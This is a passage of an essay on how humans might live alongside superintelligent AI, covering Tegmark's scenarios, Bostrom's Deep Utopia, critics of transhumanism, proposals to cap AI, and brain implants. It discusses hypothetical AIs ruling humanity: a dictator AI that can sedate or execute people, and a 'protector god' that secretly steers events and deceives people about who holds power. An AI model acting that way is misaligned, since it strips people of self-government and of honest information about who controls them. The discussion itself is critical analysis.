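| Human-only zones | Competing AIs that respect property; people run their own zones | Live much as now, but richer and healthier | Yes, to zones that mix humans, machines and hybrids |
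| Protector god | People decide most things while a hidden AI nudges events | Run their own affairs with technology they can understand | No, and many doubt that the AI exists |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI | Almost anything except harm others, make weapons or build a rival AI | They can change sectors but cannot escape the AI's rule |
| Zookeeper | One AI | Live as curiosities in its care | No |

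The human-only zones began when groups of people agreed never to sell land there to non-humans. Their residents don't really understand what the machines are doing elsewhere, but many are happy. In the mixed zones, most landowners have sold the AIs a little land for an income that will support their descendants forever. Tegmark doubts that this would last. Clever machines could persuade residents to campaign for land sales, and even a committed opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child.

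In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, everyone wears a bracelet that the AI can use to watch, sedate or execute them, and most people approve. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors for learning, art, pleasure, wilderness, traditional farming and various religions. People can move between sectors quickly, and the AI teaches every child about this right, so they are freer to leave the place where they grew up than many people are today. But nobody can choose to live outside the AI's rule, and those who wish humans could shape their own society keep quiet about it. Tegmark also expects many people to find their pleasant lives meaningless. They can climb rocks or rediscover scientific laws, but they know the AI has already done the science and the challenge is only entertainment.

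The protector god tries to avoid this by hiding. It might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s, and it gives people ideas for inventions while they sleep. It also lets some preventable suffering happen so that nobody notices it. People feel that they control their own future, and they do make most of their own decisions, but the AI chooses which of their mistakes to correct. Anyone who found out might reasonably feel cheated.

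The zookeeper keeps people for much the same reason that people keep pandas, and Tegmark points out that zoos aim to please their visitors more than the pandas. Nick Bostrom imagines a similar case in a footnote quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), where advanced aliens arrive on Earth and announce that the most important thing is to preserve its ecosystem in natural splendour. That includes its predators, and the first predators they list are psychopaths. A keeper that valued humans as specimens might deliberately preserve their flaws.

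### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what they would then have left to live for. In what he calls a "solved world", human life is "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

Losing jobs is the easier part of the problem. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls this "shallow redundancy" and thinks a leisure culture could deal with it by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation instead of preparing them for employment. "Deep redundancy" would also affect what people do for themselves. They would have no practical reason to exercise if microscopic robots could condition their bodies during sleep, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains.

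Bostrom told the podcast Clearer Thinking (*The path to utopia*, 2024) that people might also become less useful to their friends and children if AI became better company. He compared practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together and gives them shape. Without that necessity, people might turn into "contented pleasure blobs". People could still want more than they had. For example, two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht can't both have it, however rich everyone becomes. But they couldn't get a bigger yacht by working, because AI would do any job better and more cheaply.

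Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly and which might be the most important thing. He then adds "experience texture", the richer content of an experience in which someone takes pleasure in beauty or in understanding a truth. People could also do things that are valuable in themselves.

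People could give those activities an "artificial purpose" by adopting a goal that limits how they may reach it. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole using only a club, so a machine that dropped it in would be no help. The remaining defence is "sociocultural entanglement", the web of ties to other people and to traditions. If someone makes a gift by hand for a person they love, having a machine make it would not express the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which nobody else can do on their behalf.

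This is Bostrom's most convincing answer, because AI's abilities make no difference to it. A child who wants her father at the school play won't accept a substitute, even a better-informed one. Some of his other examples are more contrived. In one, a person arranges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a useful reason to climb it. Astral Codex Ten criticizes this as gimmicky, but ordinary affection creates similar reasons without anyone arranging them. They would disappear only if people stopped caring about one another, and there is good reason to worry that AI companions might lead to that.

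Some philosophers would still say that these lives lacked meaning. Hammerton reports that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces some value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant could not meet this condition. Bostrom replies that it might be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and develops a theory of meaning that allows for this. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend the theory against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Readers who think achievement matters will find little in the book to change their minds.

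### How much of this is for unaugmented people?

Much of what Bostrom promises requires people to change themselves. Human nature in his solved world is "fully malleable", and the greatest pleasures and the deepest appreciation of art need brains that nobody has now. His earlier *Letter from Utopia*, written in the voice of a future inhabitant, calls the human body "a deathtrap" and says that "new capacities are needed". Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* calls it a fantasy that humans could rule a solved universe while keeping the biology and desires they evolved on the savanna. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, adds that some people "will be more equal than others" even in utopia.

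An unaugmented person would still have ordinary pleasures, games, rituals and friends. That could be a very good life, and it would avoid some problems that augmentation creates. Bostrom wonders whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate, and suggests that they could alter what they found interesting. A normal human lifespan is too short for this problem to arise. Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that sport would become dull if athletes had robot bodies, because the richest competitor would always win. Unaugmented neighbours could still enjoy racing each other.

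Refusing help would be the harder problem for them. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia does not apply and a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Astral Codex Ten's review asks what should happen if the climber then changes her mind and begs for rescue. If the AI saves her, the danger was never quite real, but if it doesn't, it lets her die for a rule she no longer accepts. The review suggests that arguing over such rules could give people something worthwhile to do, since even utopia would need politics. A community that refused advanced medicine would face the same problem whenever a child fell ill, and the child would not have chosen to live there.

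### Children, retired people and landowners

Many people, including children, already live well without doing anything the economy needs. Few adults look back on childhood as pointless. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom suggests that people may miss being young because others took care of them and they could spend their days playing in a "smaller, cozier, more human-sized lifeworld". Childhood shows that people can be both dependent and happy, but children expect to grow up, and much of their play prepares them for it. An adult who knew that their guardian would never hand over control would have a very different life, even if they were just as well cared for.

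Retired people are a better comparison because they are adults with full legal rights, and nobody expects them to go back to work. Many enjoy retirement, which is good evidence that people can live well after they stop being useful. It is weaker evidence that people could live well without ever having been useful, because retirees can look back on decades of work or raising a family, and many still look after grandchildren or run local clubs. No society has tried having its whole population live as retirees from birth.

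Hereditary landowners come closer, since some lived on rents from birth to death. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays a game and reads Jane Austen by the fire. He is probably happy, and nobody accuses him of cheating at life. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought less of such people, and The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us* cites his fear that abundance would spread their habits. But the aristocrat also had rank. Servants obeyed him, tenants deferred to him, and he or his relatives often helped govern the country. Unaugmented people in a world run by AI would have the leisure without the rank, so their position might be closer to a pet's than to his.

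Keynes also predicted that within a century people would hardly need to work. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people now work perhaps 25% less and have taken most of the gains as higher consumption, much of it to keep up with their neighbours. People may want less leisure than they imagine, or they may keep working because nobody wants to be the first to fall behind. If the second explanation is right, a world where no one could get ahead by working would be a relief.

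Children, retired people and landowners all depend on other humans. Parents remember being children, and workers who pay for pensions expect to draw one, so the people in charge have a reason to be fair even if they aren't unusually kind. An AI lacks this reason because it has never been an unaugmented human and doesn't expect to become one.

### Dignity and self-government

Even a very comfortable life under AI might lack dignity, because the people living it would have no real control over their society. The usual reply is that most people have never had much control, so if dignity required it, hardly anyone would ever have had dignity. A medieval peasant, for example, had no influence over kings or plagues. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the demand that a person make some unique and important contribution to the world, noting that "most people already don't do these things".

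That is a good reply to someone who thinks a life needs a grand purpose, but it is less convincing as a defence of rule by AI. Peasants, unlike the inhabitants of a zoo, fed their families by their own work, and their lords depended on them. People with almost no individual influence have also brought down governments by acting together. Bernal thought that ordinary rulers who used science to keep the masses docile would grow inefficient and be overthrown by the clever people they had excluded. He made an exception for rulers who were scientists themselves and kept increasing their power over the world, and a superintelligence would fit that exception very well.

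Whether this loss matters depends partly on what freedom is. Someone who measures freedom by the number of things a person can do should think that a citizen of the Culture is freer than anyone alive today. Political philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold instead that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By their standard, even a benevolent AI dictator takes away people's freedom. Rules that bound the AI would help only if people could enforce them, and whether they could keep that power is a separate question.

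A ruling AI could treat people with more or less respect. Tegmark's dictator is open about its power, while his protector god leaves people more decisions but deceives them about who holds power. A better arrangement would tell people the truth, let them settle their own local affairs, and give them somewhere to go that the AI did not run. Many people might willingly accept such a life, especially if they had been poor or ill, and they would not be foolish to do so. But they would also be choosing for their descendants, who might want to run the world themselves and have no way to regain control.

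## The case against both merging and rule by AI

Someone who doesn't want their descendants to live under an AI guardian may also not want them to become part machine. Few critics of transhumanism argue against both. Philosophers, theologians and social critics have mostly opposed remaking people, while a newer group of scientists, executives and politicians wants to stop AI from taking charge. The older critics need the newer ones to succeed, because a person who refuses an implant in a world that AI already runs still has to live on whatever terms the AI or its owners offer.

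### A shared human nature

Transhumanists call people who oppose using technology to alter human nature "bioconservatives". The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama is probably the best known. He wrote *Transhumanism* (2004) for a *Foreign Policy* series on the world's most dangerous ideas, and thought transhumanism might harm equality first. The US Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, but in 1776 that left out women and black people. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human entitles a person to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this rests on a belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or even intelligence.

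Transhumanists want to modify that essence. If some people turned themselves into something superior, they might claim superior rights, and those left behind could no longer appeal to a shared nature. Fukuyama still held this view in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker. He said that human rights ultimately depend on human nature, so changing our nature will change our rights. He worried more about heritable gene editing than about drugs or other treatments whose effects end when the person who takes them dies.

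He also warned that people's good traits are connected to their bad ones. Without aggression, he thought, people couldn't defend themselves, and without jealousy they would never feel love. Removing one trait would therefore change others, with results nobody could predict.

Bostrom replied in 2004 that the only real danger in transhumanism was that people might find it more attractive than Fukuyama's alternative. His fuller answer, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), distinguishes dignity as moral status, especially an inalienable right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character. He argues that posthumans could have both. Fukuyama seems to fear that giving moral status to new kinds of being would take it away from someone else, but Western societies extended full status to women, non-white people and men without property without having to take it from anyone.

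Bostrom also doubts that augmented and unaugmented people would form hostile camps. The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi had proposed treating human cloning and inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. They feared that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first. Bostrom instead expects a continuum of people modified in different ways. He points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10% but don't.

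This is a good answer when the differences between people are modest. Tall people have no common interest in ruling short ones, and they aren't so much more capable that they could ignore the police. Bostrom saw that his answer might fail for a being that could take over the planet. He wrote that anyone launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than not launching it. In 2005 he could set such a being aside as science fiction, but it is the case that matters most to people worried about a world run by AI.

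Fukuyama never manages to say what the human essence is, though he names it "Factor X" in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*. If rights required an unaltered genome, a child born with an engineered resistance to malaria would lose them, which is absurd. His fear for human rights makes more sense if it doesn't depend on an essence, because people may find it easier to respect one another's rights when nobody is powerful enough to do without everyone else's cooperation.

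### Gifts and designs

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, suspected that turning a man into more than a man might in itself dehumanize him, as turning him into a cockroach would. He predicted that complete technical mastery of human nature would end in mediocrity and drug-induced contentment, with man as "a contented cow". He cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as one example.

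Bostrom answers that nature also gives people cancer, dementia and a capacity for genocide, so they shouldn't keep a trait just because it is natural. He adds that the citizens of *Brave New World* are not posthuman, since their rulers deliberately stunt their minds. He called Kass's prediction exceedingly pessimistic, but later expressed much the same worry in *Deep Utopia*. Kass was wrong to call this outcome inevitable, but he had noticed a real danger. Comfort creates that danger as much as augmentation does, so unaugmented people in a well-kept human zoo would face it too.

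The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with who does the designing. In *The Future of Human Nature* he worried that people who knew someone had programmed their hereditary features might feel less free to choose their own lives. He also worried that they would no longer stand in a symmetrical relation to the person who had programmed them, because they couldn't dispute a genetic choice the way a daughter can dispute how her parents brought her up.

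Bostrom replies that a designed child would have as much choice as one whose genes were picked by chance, and perhaps more if the changes made her healthier or more talented. In the 1970s people predicted that test-tube babies would suffer similar psychological harm, and they were entirely wrong. That is good evidence against a forecast about how designed children would feel. It is weaker evidence about equality, because the parents of test-tube babies chose to have a child but not what the child would be like.

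Habermas's argument doesn't rule out the merging Musk and Sutskever have in mind, since an adult who accepts an implant has chosen it, unlike a child whose parents chose its genes. The argument applies better to what might happen afterwards. If an interface wrote to the brain and received regular updates, the company that made it could keep changing how its customers thought, and they would have no such power over the company.

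Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the wish for mastery he sees behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that people who see their talents as gifts have a reason to share what they earn with less lucky people. If people chose their abilities, the successful would think they had made themselves and would see others as unfit. That attitude in augmented people would be bad if unaugmented people depended on their goodwill.

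A transhumanist can reply that musicians practise for hours a day and still feel grateful for their talent. Luck would also remain, because nobody chooses to be born to parents who can afford an implant. Sandel may be right that successful people would forget their luck, as many already do.

### The body and the soul

The Catholic Church has recently said a great deal about both transhumanism and AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, criticizes transhumanists in a footnote for treating the body as an obstacle. Catholics hold that spirit and matter together form a single nature, so the body shares in a person's dignity. The soul is not inside the body the way a program is inside a computer. On this view, someone who copied a mind into a machine would leave out part of the person.

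The note also says that machines can calculate but not think, and that only human beings can be morally responsible. It warns that people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves are committing idolatry. AI could be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because it at least seems to speak. People who worship AI would really be worshipping humanity, and would become slaves to their own work. The Vatican concludes that people should use AI only as a tool to complement human intelligence.

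Whether machines truly think makes little difference to whether they end up in charge, because a ministry can hand its decisions to a system that merely calculates, as long as the results are good enough. The point about responsibility is more useful, because if AI systems can't be responsible for what they do, a state that leaves its decisions to them may have nobody who can properly answer for a wrongful conviction or a famine.

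*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which the International Theological Commission published in March 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's permission, calls transhumanism both naive and arrogant. But the theologians accept the wish to surpass oneself as part of human nature. Dante used the word "transumanar" in the *Paradiso* for going beyond the human, and they take him to mean union with God through grace. In their view, transhumanists are trying to achieve through technology what people can only receive from God.

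Two of the International Theological Commission's criticisms would make sense to an atheist. One is that an ideal of endless improvement makes people wonder whether ordinary humans still have a right to exist, or have become "superfluous". The other is that people built hospitals, schools and similar institutions to meet shared needs, and anyone who no longer aged or fell ill would have less reason to keep the hospitals open. The commission fears that powerful people will stop sharing everyone else's needs. This could happen at the same time as what Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is that institutions will stop needing people's work.

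The Church's own answer to people who feel unnecessary is that God wanted each of them to exist, so nobody is superfluous whatever machines can do. That may settle the question of worth for a believer, but it leaves open who controls the food supply, the kind of question the Church's social teaching has long addressed. Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the race to build AI could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power and turns people into data points.

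Religious transhumanists think the Church has drawn the line in the wrong place. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association affirm that God's mission includes renewing humanity, and that Christ calls people to take part by working against illness, hunger and death. The Mormon Transhumanist Association says science and technology are among the means God has provided for people to become more like him. Believers who pray for a cure also take antibiotics, so they don't think a gift from God has to arrive without human effort.

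The theologians, too, welcome medical progress. Their charge that transhumanists despise the body is fair to those who hope to leave it behind, but it seems unfair to Aubrey de Grey, who has spent his career trying to keep bodies in good repair.

### Eugenics and the TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, criticize transhumanism for its origins and its politics. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* takes its name from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping movements drive the race to build general AI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, whose proponents tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their account, the eugenicists' successors still rank people by intelligence and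 want to perfect the species, but hope to do it with new technology. They recommend building AI for well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

Transhumanism has some real connection to eugenics, since Julian Huxley was a eugenicist, but the connection through him is weak if the modern movement coined its name independently. Bostrom answers that governments ran the worst eugenics programmes, and that transhumanists want to keep governments out of these decisions. They would let adults choose what to do with their own bodies and let parents choose for their children.

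James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because it groups people who disagree about politics and often about AI, and they complained that it ignored a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Farman does find considerable variety, including socially progressive transhumanists and proposals for a Black transhuman liberation theology, but he also finds that the money and power lie mostly with Silicon Valley libertarians.

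Transhumanism's historical links to eugenics don't settle whether it is wrong. Some early campaigners for birth control were eugenicists, and that is no reason to ban contraception. Thomas has a better argument that doesn't depend on this history. He points out that calling a change an "enhancement" means ranking some ways of being human above others. Transhumanists usually avoid this difficulty by leaving the choice to individuals. But individuals will choose from what companies decide to sell, and Thomas thinks transhumanists neglect this because they expect the technology to be so radical that present social conditions won't matter. Those conditions will determine who develops the technology and for what purpose.

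### Minds as pure information

The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles opens *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her reaction to a passage in Moravec's *Mind Children* about transferring a mind to a computer. Moravec's dream struck her as a nightmare, and she wondered how a clever person could come to believe that a mind can be separated from its body.

Hayles traces the belief that a person is a pattern of information, separable from the body, to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon worked out how to measure information. In his theory, a message that had probability *p* of being sent carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The result of a fair coin toss has a probability of one half, so it carries one bit. Shannon deliberately left out what messages mean and what they travel through, which made sense for telephone engineering. Researchers in cybernetics then described people, animals and thermostats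 alike as systems that process information. Hayles argues that later writers went further and saw the pattern as the real person and the body as a replaceable container. She thinks information always needs some material form, and that human thought depends on the particular body in which it developed.

Her history also helps explain what is odd about Musk's comparison of people with computers in bits per second. Bits measure how many alternatives a message rules out, so they don't measure its importance. For example, a president who answers "yes" when a general asks whether to launch the missiles has sent one bit.

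Transhumanists don't have to believe in minds made of pure information. A functionalist like Max More can agree that every mind needs a physical system to run on, and an emulation could have a robot body or a simulated one with simulated hormones. Hayles shows how the idea of minds as pure information became respectable, but not that it is false. How much of the body a copy must include is partly a scientific question. For now, her argument counts against uploading but has little force against implants, which leave the patient's body in place.

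### Would a merge end the species?

Torres has also accused Sam Altman of wanting to bring about human extinction while claiming to prevent it. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article for *The Nation*, Torres (2026) notes that Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of merging was uploading brains to the cloud. Altman said he would love that, and later signed up with Nectome, a company that offered to preserve customers' brains for uploading. Torres argues that uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories at will, so they would be a new species of "digital posthumans". Truthdig concludes that Altman's only way for humanity to avoid extinction is for it to go extinct.

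Whether merging would end the human species depends first on the degree of merging. A woman with a brain implant is still human, and her children will be born without one, so the milder forms of merging in Altman's essay would not end the species. But if everyone on Earth moved into software, *Homo sapiens* would have no living members. Torres is right that this would be extinction in the ordinary biological sense.

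Universal uploading might make the human species extinct without anybody dying. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which the species disappears, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Universal uploading would be terminal but not final. By Bostrom's best-known definition, an existential catastrophe destroys intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically limits its potential, so the end of the human species need not be one. Torres and Bostrom could therefore agree on all the facts about an uploaded civilisation and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

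Most people dread extinction because everyone would die and no one would come after them. If uploading preserved the people who underwent it, neither would happen. People would still lose a way of life that includes birth, childhood, bodily pleasure and growing old, and someone who values these highly could reasonably call that a disaster. If uploading did not preserve people, everyone would die, and the software left behind would still report that nothing had gone wrong.

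Torres also argues that the rich would keep the merge to themselves and shut out "the 99.9 percent". This may well be true, but it undermines the charge of extinction, because nearly everyone would still be human. The species would end only if the merged people or their AI killed the rest or left them unable to live. Truthdig says that Altman expects those who don't merge to be enslaved, which goes beyond what he said. He told *The New Yorker* that without a merge, either humans would enslave AI or AI would enslave humans. He didn't discuss what would happen to people who declined while others went ahead.

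Torres raises a more practical objection more briefly, asking who would own the computers that uploaded people ran on. The owner could switch those people off, edit them or raise their rent. People who uploaded themselves to avoid depending on AI companies might end up depending on one to be able to think. A tyrant could also torture a digital mind for ever, since it would not age, according to Truthdig.

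### AI as a tool

None of these critics has shown how unaugmented people could keep AI from running the world. One attempt comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments "close the gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. He thinks the danger lies in combining these three properties. A program that predicts protein shapes may be highly capable, but it does only one job. A self-driving car acts on its own but can't run a company. A system with all three properties could replace a person instead of helping one.

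Aguirre would let companies build almost everything else. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes a world where AI remains a human tool, with many powerful forms of AI and new institutions to manage them.

People who argue for merging assume that organisations which leave decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't. Aguirre replies that governments decide what competitors may do. *Keep the Future Human* lists things people have chosen to limit or avoid, including weapons of mass destruction, space weapons, eugenics and the bioengineering of humans. His precedents therefore include a success of the bioconservatives. Aviation is a more everyday example. Autopilots do most of the flying on a modern airliner, but regulators still require two pilots, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying without them. If the law required people to make the important decisions,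 organisations would compete to find the best combination of people and tools, and unaugmented people would have less reason to merge.

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, proposed a more ambitious alternative, a "humanist superintelligence" that would far exceed people in fields such as medical diagnosis but would work within set limits, without a high degree of autonomy, and always in the service of humanity. Unlike Aguirre, who would keep superintelligence from being built, Suleyman would allow it in systems that he considered sufficiently contained. His approach would demand a lot of AI companies, because the company that set the limits would also make money by loosening them.

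Keeping an AI tool from becoming an agent is hard. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an AI that acts will usually be more useful than one that only gives advice, so customers will push companies to turn tools into agents. OpenAI says it builds tools, but the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was already uncomfortably close to Aguirre's gate.

Even an AI that only gave advice could end up governing if officials routinely approved whatever it recommended. Aguirre's plan would therefore need tools that people can understand and that act only when told to. Checking whether officials understand an AI's advice may be harder than what regulators do when they require two pilots and test whether both can fly.

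### What rivals would have to accept

A company that stopped on its own would lose customers and staff to one that carried on, so the rule has to bind every company. Aguirre wants governments to track and cap the computing power used for AI. He suggests limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Developers of systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence would be strictly liable for any harm the systems cause, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The caps are enforceable in principle because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. These limits would have to fall over time, since researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

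Some American politicians want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Reason* magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. If so, supporters would have to persuade people to give up AI they already have, which is harder than persuading them not to build something new. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

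An American law would not stop a Chinese company. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think". Whether he is right depends on whether governments believe they could control superintelligence. A government that expects it to escape its builder's control has good reason to stop its own companies whatever its rivals do. But if a government thinks it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate other countries, stopping means giving up that power and perhaps letting an enemy have it. For a treaty to work, every government would have to resist that temptation.

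Aguirre has since tried to remove the incentive to build superintelligence. His later essay *Control Inversion*, which Keep the Future Human promotes, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their owners. Musk agrees that humans could not control such a system, but he is building AI anyway. Fear of losing control is evidently not enough to make someone stop if they expect others to carry on.

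So each side would need to see what the other was doing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Large data centres are much easier to find than laboratories growing germs because they use so much electricity, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips inside were computing.

Many transhumanists would not want such a treaty to succeed, at least not permanently. Torres quotes an open letter of October 2026 in which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander prefers the plan set out in *AI 2040*, which gives scientists time to make AI safe. According to Torres, the good future in that document has people willingly handing all power to virtuous AIs. The writer Will Solfiac was shocked that so many people in AI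 safety preferred this future to continuing human progress without creating anything smarter than humans.

Alexander's objection applies to a permanent ban, which Aguirre isn't asking for. He would let humanity go further after a worldwide discussion and with strong safety guarantees. In the meantime, some people would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, although specialised tools might cure many of those diseases too. A limit that people can lift later is easier to justify than one that binds their descendants forever, but it may be harder to enforce, because a country that expects the limit to end has a reason to prepare for that.

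## What brain implants and brain emulation can do

As of December 2026, brain implants are experimental medical devices for people who have lost the ability to move or speak. Surgeons have implanted them in a few dozen patients, and the best devices now let a paralysed man hold a conversation and keep a full-time job. Merging with AI would require much more, including some capabilities that making today's implants faster would not provide.

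### From a firing neuron to a moving cursor

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode can pick up the change. When someone tries to move a paralysed hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, usually still fire, because the damage is further along, in the spinal cord or the nerves. An implant records the firing, and a computer works out which movement the person was attempting.

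*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Its participant has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The equipment samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and filters out interference. It then counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, since each crossing suggests that a neuron has fired, and measures the power of the signal. These two measurements from each of the 256 electrodes give 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

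A program called a decoder turns these numbers into cursor movements. To train it, the researchers ask the man to imagine moving towards targets on a screen, so they know which direction he intended during each pattern of activity. The simplest decoder multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get the cursor's horizontal speed, then does the same with different weights for its vertical speed. The man watches the cursor and corrects its course, as anyone does with a mouse. A second decoder detects when he tries to squeeze his hand and treats the attempt as a click.

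Decoders go out of date because the signals drift from day to day. The man needed about two minutes of calibration each day to get control of the cursor, and a better decoder cut this to less than one. Neuralink tries to solve the problem with far more data. According to SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026), the company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trial participants to find patterns that stay stable as individual signals shift. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), an academic project with a similar aim, used 2,000 hours. Neuralink says that some of its decoders now last weeks instead of days, and that some users calibrate for about ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

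### Measuring control in bits per second

Researchers usually test cursor control on a grid. One square lights up, the participant tries to click it, and another lights up. They then calculate a score:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / seconds

N is the number of squares. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a guide on the fan site ElonX, traces the formula to the Stanford neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy and his colleagues. They subtract one from N because they treat one target as a delete key. They subtract the errors because a person typing this way would need another selection to delete each mistake.

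Suppose someone using a grid of 30 by 30 squares makes 63 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute. N is 900, log₂(899) is about 9.8, and the net number of correct selections is 60, or one per second, so the bit rate is about 9.8 bits per second. Doubling the number of squares at the same pace would add only about one bit per second, whereas doubling the pace would double the bit rate.

Neuralink's test is a game called Webgrid. On its *Play Webgrid* page, the company says that participants have passed 10 bits per second and that the score also depends on how many types of click the player uses. In October 2026 it announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, which would mean about 66 net correct selections a minute on a 35-by-35 grid with a single type of click.

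University groups have reported lower scores. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* reports that three people averaged between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that the man with ALS averaged 2.90 bits per second on a 14-by-14 grid and selected the right square 93% of the time. Laboratories use different grids and rules, so small differences between scores mean little, but Neuralink's lead is too large to explain that way.

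Neuralink has been slower to improve on its own record. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 bits per second in June 2024, so the record rose by only 19% in more than two years. In August 2024, Musk expected Neuralink to start beating the world record by orders of magnitude, reaching 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million in five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

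A shortage of electrodes doesn't explain the slow progress. Arbaugh set his record after most of the fine threads in his brain had slipped out of place, with only about 15% of his electrodes active. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes that collect around 200 million bits of raw data per second, and its wireless link can send about a million. Almost all of this data describes electrical activity, and only about ten bits reflect the person's choice of a square. The best score at Neuralink was 17.1 bits per second, by an employee playing by hand. A cursor game measures little more than how fast a person picks targets. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second.

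### From firing neurons to words

Decoding speech takes more steps. As the man with ALS tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds the probability that he is attempting each of 39 English speech sounds. A language model then searches a 125,000-word vocabulary for the words that best fit both the sounds and ordinary English. If the sounds could be either "recognise speech" or "wreck a nice beach", it usually picks the first. When he stops, a larger language model compares the best candidates. The final sentence appears about two seconds later, and a synthetic voice modelled on his voice before the illness can read it aloud.

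The electrodes pick up his attempts to move his mouth and throat, so he has to try to say each word. He made sounds at first, then found it less tiring to mouth the words silently. Decoding words that someone only imagines would come closer to what people mean by reading thoughts. The American company Paradromics said in September 2026 that recordings from its first participant show distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech. It has not yet turned her imagined speech into conversation.

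The language models make the system much more accurate, but they produce fluent English even when the signal is unclear. The system decoded one of the man's attempts as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated "mostly correct".

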